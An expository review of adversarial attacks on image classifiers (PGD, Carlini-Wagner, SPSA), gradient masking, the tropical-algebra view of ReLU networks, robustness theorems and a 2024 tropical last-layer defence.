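# Piecewise-Linear and Tropical Neural Networks as a Defence Against Adversarial Attacks

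## Adversarial examples, piecewise-linear networks and tropical algebra

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The usual setting is image recognition, where a neural network takes a picture as a list of pixel values, computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest score. The decision boundary consists of the inputs where two classes tie for the highest score, and an adversarial example lies just across that boundary from a picture that the network classified correctly. The change can be too small for a person to notice. In a well-known demonstration from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), adding such a faint pattern to a photograph changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time.

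One family of proposed defences changes the network's arithmetic to tropical arithmetic, so that maxima, minima and sums shape the decision boundary. Much of the evidence for these defences consists of failed attacks. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) explains that a failed attack can mean either that the decision boundary is far from ordinary inputs, or that adversarial examples remain close by and the attack cannot find them. The paper calls the second case obscurity and defines it as the gap between the worst loss that exists near the input and the loss the attack reached. Nobody can compute that gap exactly for a realistic network, so the strength of the evidence depends heavily on the details of the attacks.

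### Attackers and budgets

To make "slightly" precise, let x be the original image, x′ the altered one and δ = x′ − x the perturbation. The perturbation budget ε is the maximum size of δ allowed, measured in a stated norm. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes of all pixels, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel.

The same change to an image can have very different sizes in the three norms. MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 grey pixels per image, with values from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel by 0.1 gives a perturbation of size 0.1 in ℓ∞, 2.8 in ℓ2 and 78.4 in ℓ1, while turning a single pixel from black to white gives size 1 in all three. A budget therefore has to specify its norm. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common choice is ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞, or about 0.031. In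 *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but argue that a network which fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

Budgets limit what the attacker may do, and a second assumption covers what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the architecture and all the weights, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only query the network, and may get back all the scores or just the winning label. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker, following the old cryptographic principle that a system's design will not stay secret. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a particular class. Results are usually summarised by the error under attack, which is the share of test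 inputs that the network misclassifies after the attack. Robust accuracy is 100% minus that share.

### How the attacks search

Projected gradient descent (PGD) works inside a fixed budget. The attacker picks a loss L that is large when the network is wrong, starts at a random point within the budget, and computes how the loss changes with each pixel. Then comes a small step uphill, and a projection that moves the point back inside the budget if the step has left it. In the ℓ∞ norm one round is

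xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign ∇L(xₜ, y) ),

where y is the correct class, α the step size and Proj a clipping of each pixel to within ε of its original value. The sign appears because, under ℓ∞, moving every pixel by the full step costs no more than moving one. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give the rule for any norm: step in the direction of steepest ascent for that norm. In ℓ2 this is the gradient scaled to unit length. In ℓ1 the whole step can go into the single pixel with the largest gradient. A single ℓ∞ step of size ε from the original image is the fast gradient sign method, the cheap attack behind the GoogLeNet demonstration.

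In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) examined how reliably PGD finds the worst case by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from conventional networks, however, and tropical defences change the architecture. Carlini and colleagues warn that such changes are likely to affect how well the standard attacks perform.

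The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack has no fixed budget. It looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. In the ℓ2 version that Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out, the attacker minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( best other score − target score, −κ ).

The first term is the squared distance. The second is positive while any class other than the target has the highest score, and reaches zero at a tie. The constant κ is normally zero, but a positive value can be used to require a clear lead for the target. An untargeted version replaces the difference with the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The change of variable x′ = ½(tanh w + 1) keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, so the attacker can run plain gradient descent on w. The weight c balances the two terms. If c is too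 small, descent hardly leaves the original image, and if it is too large, descent crosses the boundary and ends further away than necessary. Carlini and Wagner choose c by binary search and add several random starting points near the original image, because descent can get stuck in a poor local minimum.

They also compared seven versions of the second term, and the worst led to perturbations three times as large as the best. The worst was cross-entropy, the usual training loss. It depends on the probabilities that the network computes from its scores, and those saturate when the network is confident. The average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, so no single c suits both places. The choice of formula doesn't change the decision boundary, so this difference comes entirely from the search.

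Some networks have no usable gradient. To attack these, Uesato and colleagues adapted an older optimisation method, SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which needs only the network's scores. The attacker draws a random vector v whose entries are all +1 or −1, evaluates the margin at x + rv and x − rv for some probe size r, and divides the difference by 2r. This gives the average slope along v, which is multiplied by v to get a crude estimate of the gradient. Averaging over many random vectors reduces the noise. The attacker then steps towards a smaller margin, projects the result back into the perturbation budget and repeats. SPSA measures changes over a finite distance, rather than the infinitesimal neighbourhood described by an exact gradient, which can help where the surface is flat or jagged.

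PGD is also used for defence in adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs that an attack has already perturbed. For each batch of images, an inner loop runs PGD to raise the loss within the perturbation budget, and an outer loop adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used this method to reach more than 89% robust accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked the method in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) and could not invalidate its claims, although they note that training against ℓ∞ perturbations gives only limited protection against perturbations measured in other norms. Tramèr and colleagues found that when the inner attack fails to find adversarial examples reliably, the trained network does not resist stronger attacks.

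### Linear regions

Most of these attacks were built for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Two of them are enough to show the geometry. Take inputs with two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and let

h₁ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0),  h₂ = max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0),  f = h₁ + h₂ − 0.1.

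Here f is the score of class B minus the score of class A, so the network predicts B when f is positive. Each neuron is active on one side of a straight line, and the two lines divide the plane into four regions.

| Where | First neuron | Second neuron | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | off | off | −0.1 |
| x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | on | off | x₁ − x₂ − 0.1 |
| x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 1 | off | on | x₁ + x₂ − 1.1 |
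| x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 1 | on | on | 2x₁ − 1.1 |

On each piece, f is affine, meaning it is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. These pieces are called linear regions, and a network whose input space divides into linear regions is piecewise linear. The decision boundary f = 0 is a chain of three straight segments, one in each region where f is not constant. Maxout units, which output the largest of several affine functions, also give piecewise-linear networks.

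This tiny network shows how an attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists. The point (0.4, 0.5) belongs to class A, and both neurons are off there. The boundary is 0.1 away in ℓ∞, so an attacker with a budget of 0.2 could move to (0.6, 0.3), where f = 0.2 and the answer is B. However, PGD started at the original point computes a gradient of zero and never moves. Random starts help because only half of the square of allowed inputs lies in the flat region, and PGD from the other half reaches class B. Ten random starts would all fail about once in a thousand attempts. SPSA with a probe size of 0.1 can escape from the original point because its probes reach past the flat region. Its estimates average to a direction of increasing x₁, and (0.6, 0.5) is already in class B.

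### Max-plus algebra and the theorem of 2018

Tropical, or max-plus, algebra uses the real numbers and −∞ but redefines addition and multiplication. The tropical sum of two numbers is their maximum and the tropical product is their ordinary sum, so 3 ⊕ 5 = 5 and 3 ⊙ 5 = 8. Tropical division is ordinary subtraction, but there is no tropical subtraction, because the smaller number can't be recovered from the maximum. The tropical power xᵃ equals a · x in ordinary arithmetic, so a tropical monomial is an affine function with non-negative integer slopes. A tropical polynomial is the maximum of finitely many such functions, so its graph is convex and made of flat pieces. A tropical rational function is one tropical polynomial minus another, and it can have both convex and concave bends.

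A ReLU layer fits this form after one rearrangement. Let A be its matrix of weights and b its biases. Split A into A₊, which holds the positive entries, and A₋, which holds the sizes of the negative ones, so that A = A₊ − A₋. Then

max(Ax + b, 0) = max(A₊x + b, A₋x) − A₋x.

Both parts on the right have non-negative weights, and the second counts as a maximum with only one term. For the first neuron above, max(x₁ − x₂, 0) becomes max(x₁, x₂) − x₂. The whole two-neuron network becomes

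f + 0.1 = max( 2x₁ + x₂ − 1, x₁ + 2x₂ − 1, x₁, x₂ ) − x₂,

with four terms in the maximum, one for each linear region.

The same construction extends to deeper networks. A second layer takes weighted sums of such differences. Positive weights keep the two parts of each difference in place and negative weights swap them, so the result is again a difference H − G of tropical polynomials. Applying the next ReLU gives max(H − G, 0) = max(H, G) − G, which has the same form. In *Tropical Geometry of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Naitzat and Lim (2018) used this recursion to prove that every output of a feedforward ReLU network is a tropical rational function of the input and, conversely, that every tropical rational function is the output of some such network. A network with several outputs is therefore a tropical rational map.

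The theorem requires integer weights, because they become exponents of tropical monomials, but the biases may be any real numbers. Each activation must have the form max(z, t) with a fixed threshold t, which covers ReLU (t = 0) and a neuron with no activation (t = −∞) but excludes smooth functions such as the sigmoid. Zhang and colleagues regard the integer condition as mild, since rational weights can approximate real ones arbitrarily closely and multiplying by a common multiple of the denominators makes them integers. For real weights, they prove that a ReLU network is still a difference of two maxima, but with real exponents. They also credit an earlier result by Arora and colleagues, who showed that ReLU networks with real weights correspond to continuous piecewise-linear functions, without using tropical terminology.

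Zhang and colleagues use the tropical form to bound the number of linear regions in a network. For one hidden layer of n neurons and d inputs (n at least d), the bound is the sum of the binomial coefficients "n choose i" for i from 0 to d. For two neurons in the plane this is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The bound grows polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. They merge neighbouring polyhedra that share one affine function, so their regions need not be convex. They also show that the decision boundary of a two-class network lies inside a tropical hypersurface, the set of points where at least two terms of a tropical polynomial tie for the maximum.

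None of this bounds the distance from an image to that boundary. The theorem classifies the functions that ReLU networks can compute, and it applies equally to ReLU networks that PGD fools easily. If a tropical defence works, the reason must be a more specific feature, such as a final layer that compares classes by tropical distance, which is the largest minus the smallest coordinate of the difference between two vectors.

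### Certificates, gradient masking and its warning signs

Carlini and Wagner describe two ways to measure robustness. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance from an input to the decision boundary, while a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation within a stated radius changes the prediction for that input, gives a lower bound.

The simplest certificates use a Lipschitz constant, the most a function's output can change per unit change of its input, in stated norms. If the margin at an input is m and the margin function has Lipschitz constant L, no perturbation smaller than m/L can bring the margin to zero. In the two-neuron network, the margin at (0.4, 0.5) is 0.1 and f changes by at most 2 per unit of ℓ∞ distance, so the certified radius is 0.05. The true distance is 0.1. The certificate is correct but loose by a factor of two, because it uses the steepest slope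 anywhere and the function is flatter around this point. Carlini and colleagues note another limitation, that a certificate covers only the inputs that someone has checked.

When a defence has no robustness certificate, one has to judge the attacks used to test it. Gradient masking occurs when a defence's gradients mislead or stall the attacker even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients when the defence's design makes this unavoidable. They distinguish gradients that are missing or wrong, gradients that are random because the defence is randomised, and gradients that vanish or explode in very deep computations. The remedy is an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues used such attacks to defeat all thirteen defences they studied, although most of the papers proposing those defences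 had already reported adaptive attacks.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) checks a defence against each one, and the last column of the table gives the defence's robust accuracies as an example of passing results.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious | A defence without the sign |
|---|---|---|
| One-step attacks do better than iterative ones | Many small steps should find at least as much as one large step, so the iterative attack has probably stuck | 76.81% against one PGD step, 44.83% against 40 |
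| Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones | The white-box attacker has strictly more information | 70.13% against PGD examples made on another network, 44.83% against direct PGD |
| Unbounded attacks do not reach 100% success | Some input always fools the network | 0% under a very large budget |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks do not | Blind search should not beat guided search | None among 100,000 random points around each image that had survived PGD |
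| A larger budget does not bring more success | The larger budget includes everything in the smaller one | 44.83%, 26.59%, 14.66% and 8.12% at ε = 8, 16, 32 and 64 over 255 |

PGD without a random start on the two-neuron network would show four of the five signs of masking. SPSA outperforms it, it stays at its starting point however large the budget, and about a quarter of the points drawn at random within the budget of 0.2 are adversarial. The first sign is absent because a one-step attack doesn't move either. However, Athalye and colleagues say that these behaviours may not characterise every case of masking, and Carlini and colleagues warn that completely ineffective defences can probably satisfy their own, longer checklist.

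The third sign holds because an attacker without a budget can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. If the network correctly classifies the new picture as a dog, the attack has succeeded, because the original picture was of a cat. A successful perturbation therefore exists for every image, as long as the network recognises at least one image of some other class. If an attack without a budget fails, its search has missed a perturbation that exists.

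A similar conclusion holds for a finite budget if it is large enough. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn any image into the same solid grey, which no network can classify better than by guessing. They also note that the median ℓ2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so a median robustness above 9 is impossible.

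Published defences do show this sign. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) reports that the accuracy of a defence called Adversarial Interpolation never fell to 0% under PGD with the projection step removed. The same reasoning applies to the CW attack, which sets no limit on perturbation size. Its success rate should be 100%, so Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median perturbation size instead. If many images keep their correct label under CW, either the search stopped too early or the evaluators counted perturbations above some size as failures, in which case they need to state that size.

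## Ordinary ReLU networks: whether piecewise linearity protects by itself

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues allows a ReLU network to be rewritten in tropical form without changing its output for any input. Every adversarial example therefore still works, so tropical form alone can't make a network robust.

Attackers can easily fool piecewise-linear networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports results for maxout networks, which explicitly use tropical arithmetic. One such network misclassified about 1% of ordinary MNIST test digits. After a single step of the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.25 in ℓ∞, it misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

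Tropical form does not by itself make a network vulnerable either. The same paper notes that a network with one wide enough hidden layer can approximate any function, including one that stays constant around each training point. Both robust and fragile classifiers can be tropical, and they differ in more specific properties, such as the steepness of their affine pieces.

### The linear explanation

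Early guesses about adversarial examples blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues the reverse, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Suppose a score is a plain weighted sum w · x of n pixels. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε adds ε to each pixel with a positive weight and subtracts ε from each pixel with a negative one. Every pixel then pushes the score the same way, and the total change is

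ε · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n,

where m is the average size of a weight. For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, weights of average size 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the score moves by 7.84.

That is a lot, because the score of an ordinary digit is typically no larger than 2.8 if every weight has size 0.1 and the signs are random. Random noise that adds or subtracts 0.1 from each pixel moves the score by only about 0.28, because most of the changes cancel. The effect of noise grows with the square root of the number of pixels, while the effect of the attack grows with the number itself. This explains why training on noisy images hardly helped in the paper's experiments. Maxout networks trained with random noise still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of the attacked digits, depending on the type of noise, while adversarial training reduced the error to 17.9%.

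For a linear classifier, the fast gradient sign method finds the worst perturbation exactly. At ε = 0.25, it raised the error of a logistic regression classifying 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. The paper extends the argument to deep networks on the grounds that researchers designed ReLU and maxout units to behave almost linearly so that they would be easier to train. It takes the success of a one-step attack as evidence for this extension. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, called this explanation "currently generally accepted".

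### Testing the explanation with ExactLine

In a piecewise-linear network, one can check a strict version of this explanation. If an image and its adversarial version lie in the same linear region, the network is exactly affine between them and the arithmetic above applies without approximation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) introduces a tool for this check, ExactLine, which follows a straight line through input space and records each point where the network passes from one affine function to another, for example because a ReLU switches on or off.

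In the two-neuron network of the previous section, the score difference f has two linear pieces along the line from (0.4, 0.5) to the adversarial example (0.6, 0.3). It stays at −0.1 for the first quarter of the line and then rises steadily to 0.2. Trained networks have many more pieces. On lines from a black image to a CIFAR-10 photograph, Sotoudeh and Thakur counted about 2,600 pieces on average for the smallest of three convolutional networks and 14,000 for the largest.

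They then drew lines from test images to versions altered by the fast gradient sign method that the network misclassified. These much shorter lines also crossed many pieces, so the strict version failed. The adversarial direction tended to cross more pieces per unit of length than a random direction did. In one comparison on normally trained networks, the median ratio was 1.36, but the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so about a quarter of the adversarial lines crossed no more pieces per unit of length than the random ones.

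Sotoudeh and Thakur concede that the strict version is stronger than the explanation requires, because a linear approximation can still be good when the line crosses many pieces with nearly equal slopes. They therefore compared the gradient at each image with the gradients of all the pieces along the line, weighting each piece by its length. The average difference was more than 250%, which is strong evidence against the idea that the gradient stays roughly constant between an image and its adversarial version.

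The 250% figure doesn't refute the arithmetic for linear scores, or the fact that one gradient step so often succeeds. The change in a score along a line depends only on the part of the gradient that points along that line. Gradients can differ greatly in their other components while the score still rises in the attacker's direction under each of them. The figure compares whole gradients, so it doesn't show how badly the first gradient predicts the final score.

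Networks trained to resist attacks, either with PGD or with a certification-based method called DiffAI, had up to five times fewer linear pieces for the same change in input. They looked more linear near the data, which fits poorly with the claim that networks are too linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether fewer pieces make a network robust or merely accompany robustness. Some training methods widen the linear regions on purpose.

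### What the theorems establish

Experiments cover only particular networks, but several theoretical papers examine whether small adversarial perturbations must exist in whole classes of them. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, found such perturbations in most ReLU networks with random weights and layers that shrink sharply. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, found them in wider networks with one hidden layer. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed depth.

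Random weights describe a network before training. Two later papers, *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) and *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023), study networks with one hidden layer after training. All five papers measure perturbations in ℓ2 and study networks with a single output whose sign gives the class. The table scales inputs with d coordinates to a length of about √d, which is 28 for d = 784.

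| Result | Network | Main assumptions | Perturbation that flips the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Random weights, fixed depth | Each layer is much narrower than the one before | About 1, up to logarithmic factors |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Random weights, one hidden layer | For ReLU, somewhat more neurons than inputs, but not exponentially many | A constant that does not grow with d |
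| Bartlett and colleagues | Random weights, any fixed depth | No layer is too narrow compared with the widest | A constant in d, but exponential in depth |
| Vardi and colleagues | Trained, one hidden layer of any width | m nearly orthogonal training points, both classes well represented | At most of order √(d/m), for every training point |
| Frei and colleagues | Trained, one hidden layer of any width | Data in k clusters with nearly orthogonal centres, both classes well represented | At most of order √(d/k), for almost every test point |

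### Why random networks are easy to fool

The proofs for random networks rest on comparing the output with its gradient. For any small step u away from an input x,

| f(x + u) − f(x) − u · ∇f(x) | ≤ ‖u‖ · (largest change of ∇f within distance ‖u‖ of x).

If the gradient changes slowly, f is almost linear near x, and the distance to the decision boundary is roughly |f(x)| divided by the length of the gradient. The remaining step is to show that this ratio is small compared with the length of x.

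Bubeck and colleagues study a network that adds up k ReLUs, each with random weights and a random sign, and divides the total by √k. Each neuron's weighted sum behaves like a standard normal variable. Positive and negative terms largely cancel, so the output is typically about 0.7 in size. The gradient also has length about 0.7, so a step of length about 1 is enough to reach the decision boundary. An MNIST-sized input has length 28.

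The gradient of a ReLU network can change slowly even though it jumps whenever a neuron switches. A step of length 1 shifts each neuron's weighted sum by only about 1/28, so only neurons already close to zero can switch. For a step in a random direction, about 1.1% of the neurons switch and the gradient changes by about 15% of its length. With 10,000 neurons, the step crosses more than a hundred borders between linear regions, yet the function still behaves almost linearly. A large number of linear regions is therefore weak evidence against the linear explanation. The gradient comparison by Sotoudeh and Thakur is much stronger evidence against it, because it suggests that trained networks are a good deal less linear than random ones.

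Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks keep this near-linearity. Their theorem also applies only to extremely wide networks. The proof assumes that the narrowest layer has at least (Cℓ log D)²⁴⁰ˡ neurons, multiplied by a further factor for the probability of failure, where ℓ (also the l in the exponent) is the number of hidden layers, D the largest width and C an unspecified constant. With C = 1, one hidden layer and widths of about 1,000, this exceeds 10²⁰⁰. The theorem identifies a mechanism but doesn't prove that any network of practical size is vulnerable.

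In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, at depths from 2 to 8, to separate even from odd MNIST digits. They scaled the images to length 28. They then ran gradient descent on 1,000 images and, for most of them, found adversarial examples only a few units away.

Bubeck and colleagues also prove their result for smooth activation functions, so the fragility of random networks does not depend on corners in the activation. Bartlett and colleagues also show that random ReLU networks whose depth grows polynomially with the input dimension compute an almost constant function, which rules out adversarial examples. These networks are piecewise linear too, but they resist attack only because their output barely changes with the input.

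### Why training can prefer a fragile network

The theorems on trained networks start from an earlier result about gradient descent with extremely small steps. With the logistic or exponential loss, once the training loss is low enough, the weights θ settle into a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions of the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point,

where yᵢ is +1 or −1 according to the class. Training therefore favours small weights that still give every training point a clear score. For a linear classifier this amounts to pushing the boundary as far from the data as possible. Vardi and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks with a hidden layer the two aims can come apart.

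A ReLU network can be robust on clustered data if it gives each cluster its own neuron. Suppose there are 64 cluster centres in d = 784 dimensions, at right angles to each other and each of length 28, with half in each class. In Frei and colleagues' construction, the neuron for a centre μ has weights 4μ/d and bias −2. At that centre it outputs 2 and every other neuron is off. Each weight vector has length 1/7, so moving the input by less than 14 from the centre can't turn the active neuron off or any other neuron on, and the network's answer stays the same.

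A linear classifier whose weights are the sum of all 64 centres, each multiplied by its class sign and divided by d, also classifies every centre correctly, with a score of +1 or −1. But because all 64 centres contribute, its weight vector has length 8/28, and an attacker who moves the input along all of them at once can reach the boundary with a perturbation of length 3.5. Frei and colleagues prove that gradient training produces a nonlinear network with the same fault. Near any typical input, the network responds to the directions of all the clusters, although one would be enough.

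The resulting perturbation is the same for almost all inputs apart from its sign, and it works on every network of this type that training could have reached. Making the hidden layer wider doesn't help. The network still classifies new data well, so good test accuracy does not rule out this weakness.

These results cover only two-class problems, networks with one hidden layer, and standard rather than adversarial training. Nearly orthogonal data are also a special case, and the theorem of Vardi and colleagues requires fewer training points than input dimensions. In their experiments, however, the same perturbation changed the predicted class of almost all the training points even when the dataset was much larger than the theorem allows.

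Frei and colleagues also compare these networks with the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives an input the label of the closest training example. This rule is also accurate on tight clusters, and fooling it takes a perturbation of order √d. Classifying by distance can therefore avoid the vulnerability, at least when the distances are between inputs. A tropical layer measures distances between features, so an attacker can still exploit the layers that compute those features.

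### Smooth activations in adversarial training

In the best-known experiment on smooth activation functions in adversarial training, replacing ReLU with a smooth function made networks more robust, which is evidence against the idea that ReLU's corner helps against attacks. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on the ImageNet photograph collection with one PGD step per image and a budget of 4/255 in ℓ∞, then attacked it with 200 PGD steps. Robust accuracy was 33.0% with ReLU and 42.3% with SiLU, a smooth function that multiplies its input by the input's sigmoid. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 68.8% to 69.7%. Every smooth function they tried raised robust accuracy by at least 5.7 points.

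They traced part of the gain to the gradients used during training. They replaced ReLU with the parametric softplus, (1/α) log(1 + exp(αx)), which approaches ReLU as α grows. In one set of runs, they still computed outputs with ReLU and used the softplus derivative, with α = 10, only to compute gradients.

| Where the smooth derivative replaced ReLU's | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
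|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| In the attack used for training | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| In the weight updates | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| In both | 68.9% | 36.9% |
| In both, with parametric softplus also computing the outputs | about the same | 38.7% |

The first four networks in the table are all ordinary piecewise-linear ReLU networks at test time. They differ by up to 3.9 points because training produced different weights, which is further evidence that the form of the function doesn't determine its robustness.

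The same substitution helps an attacker. Xie and colleagues ran one-step PGD against two ReLU networks, using the smooth derivative in place of ReLU's own. This lowered accuracy from 16.9% to 12.9% on a normally trained network, and from 48.7% to 48.0% on an adversarially trained one. Slightly wrong gradients gave a better attack than the exact ones, so plain ReLU already causes mild gradient masking. If some of this masking persists in a 200-step attack, the ReLU network would look more robust than it is, and the smooth networks' true advantage would be larger than measured.

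Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports smooth activations, with reservations. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) gives a theoretical reason. In a smooth network, the change in the gradient is at most proportional to the change in the weights. With ReLU, the bound needs an extra constant for the gradient's jumps at the corners, and that constant does not shrink with the weight change. The paper concludes that the loss surface is more rugged when ReLU networks are adversarially trained. *RCR-AF* (2025), which proposes a new activation function, also says that smoothness improves robustness, but attributes the problem with ReLU networks to "discontinuous decision boundaries". That explanation is wrong as stated, because the output of a ReLU is continuous and only its gradient jumps.

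*Robustness as Architecture* (2025) tested smooth replacements for ReLU in models that rate image quality. Replacing every ReLU consistently improved robustness, but not enough to serve as a defence, and it sometimes made the ratings agree less well with human judgements. Smooth activations were more useful when combined with training-based defences, which fits the account by Xie and colleagues.

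*Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) reached the opposite ranking. It compared eleven activation functions in an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and judged ReLU the best, but it measured robustness only with the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack. Xie and colleagues found ReLU's gradients misleading under a one-step attack, so part of ReLU's lead could be due to gradient masking. Settling this would require an attack with many steps.

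The remaining disagreement may be about how smooth an activation should be. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) credits Xie and colleagues with showing the benefit of smoothness, but argues that earlier work had not systematically studied the activation's maximum curvature, measured by its largest second derivative. This is α/4 for the parametric softplus, or 2.5 at the setting Xie and colleagues used, and 0.5 for SiLU. SiLU did better in Xie and colleagues' experiment, 42.3% against 38.7%, but the two functions also treat negative inputs differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of curvature.

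## The tropical convolutional network of 2024: design and geometry

An ordinary ReLU network is already tropical in the sense of Zhang and colleagues' theorem, so a defence based on tropical arithmetic needs a more specific change. In *Tropical Decision Boundaries for Neural Networks Are Robust Against Adversarial Attacks*, Pasque, Teska and colleagues (2024) changed the last layer of a convolutional network. The earlier layers are ordinary and turn an image into a short list of numbers, its features. The tropical last layer stores one learned point per class, the class centre, and measures the tropical distance from the features to each centre, whereas a standard last layer would compute a weighted sum of the features for each class. The network predicts the class whose centre is nearest.

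### The layer and a worked example

For features x and a class centre a, the tropical distance is

d(x, a) = max(xᵢ − aᵢ) − min(xᵢ − aᵢ),

where the maximum and minimum run over all the features. Adding the same number to every feature raises both terms equally and leaves the distance unchanged, so only the differences between features count. To get probabilities, the network applies a softmin. Class c receives e raised to the power −d(x, a_c), divided by the sum of the same expression over all classes.

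In an example with three features and two classes, class A has its centre at (5, −5, 0), class B has its centre at (−5, 5, 0), and an image has the features (3, −1, 0). Subtracting A's centre leaves (−2, 4, 0), so the distance to A is 4 − (−2) = 6. Subtracting B's centre leaves (8, −6, 0), so the distance to B is 8 − (−6) = 14. The network classifies the image as A. Its margin, the distance to the nearest wrong centre minus the distance to the right one, is 14 − 6 = 8. Adding the same constant to every feature doesn't change the distances, so we can fix the third feature at zero and plot the other two in a plane. Swapping x₁ and x₂ swaps the two centres, so every point with x₁ = x₂ is equally far from both. No other point is, so the decision boundary is this diagonal.

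The networks in the paper are larger. For MNIST and for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the base has three convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 64 ReLUs, so the tropical layer compares 64 features with ten centres. For CIFAR-10 the base is a ResNet-50. The tropical layer has as many parameters as the linear layer it replaces and takes about as long to train, at 268 seconds against 253 on MNIST and 2,409 against 2,445 on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training took more than twenty times as long on both datasets, even though it used more processors. Pasque and colleagues present this low computational overhead as a main attraction of the design.

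The paper's code also adds a trainable bias to each distance. This departs slightly from the paper's theory, which describes the tropical bisector, the set of points at equal tropical distance from two centres. With biases, a tie occurs where the two distances differ by a fixed amount, so a trained network's boundary is generally offset from the bisector.

Pasque and colleagues also say that training moves each centre towards the tropical Fermat-Weber point of its class, the point with the smallest total tropical distance to the features of that class. The usual cross-entropy loss favours this movement because it includes the distance to the correct centre. But it also has a second term that falls as the distances to the wrong centres grow, so the best centre for classification need not be the Fermat-Weber point.

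### From evolutionary trees to images

The layer comes from evolutionary biology. Yoshida, Aliatimis and Miura (2023) designed it in *Tropical neural networks and its applications to classifying phylogenetic trees* for data about descent from common ancestors. They work with trees in which every leaf is equally far from the root. Such a tree can be written as a list of the distances between all pairs of leaves. A list describes such a tree exactly when, for any three leaves, the largest of the three distances between them occurs at least twice. For example, the distances 1, 1 and 0.5 describe a tree in which two species separated recently and the third is a more distant relative.

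This condition concerns maxima, so tropical arithmetic suits the data. Adding a positive constant to every distance lengthens the branches that end in leaves but keeps the branching pattern, so Yoshida and colleagues wanted a layer that ignores such constants. An ordinary ReLU neuron doesn't ignore them. If its weights have a positive sum, adding a sufficiently negative constant makes its output zero for every tree. Their networks began with a tropical layer, followed by ordinary layers. They generally classified simulated gene trees better than ReLU networks with the same number of hidden neurons, and also did better on trees built from 1,089 influenza gene sequences collected in New York between 1993 and 2017.

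They closed by mentioning that first experiments on images suggested robustness to gradient attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. They did not know why, and called for attacks designed for tropical networks.

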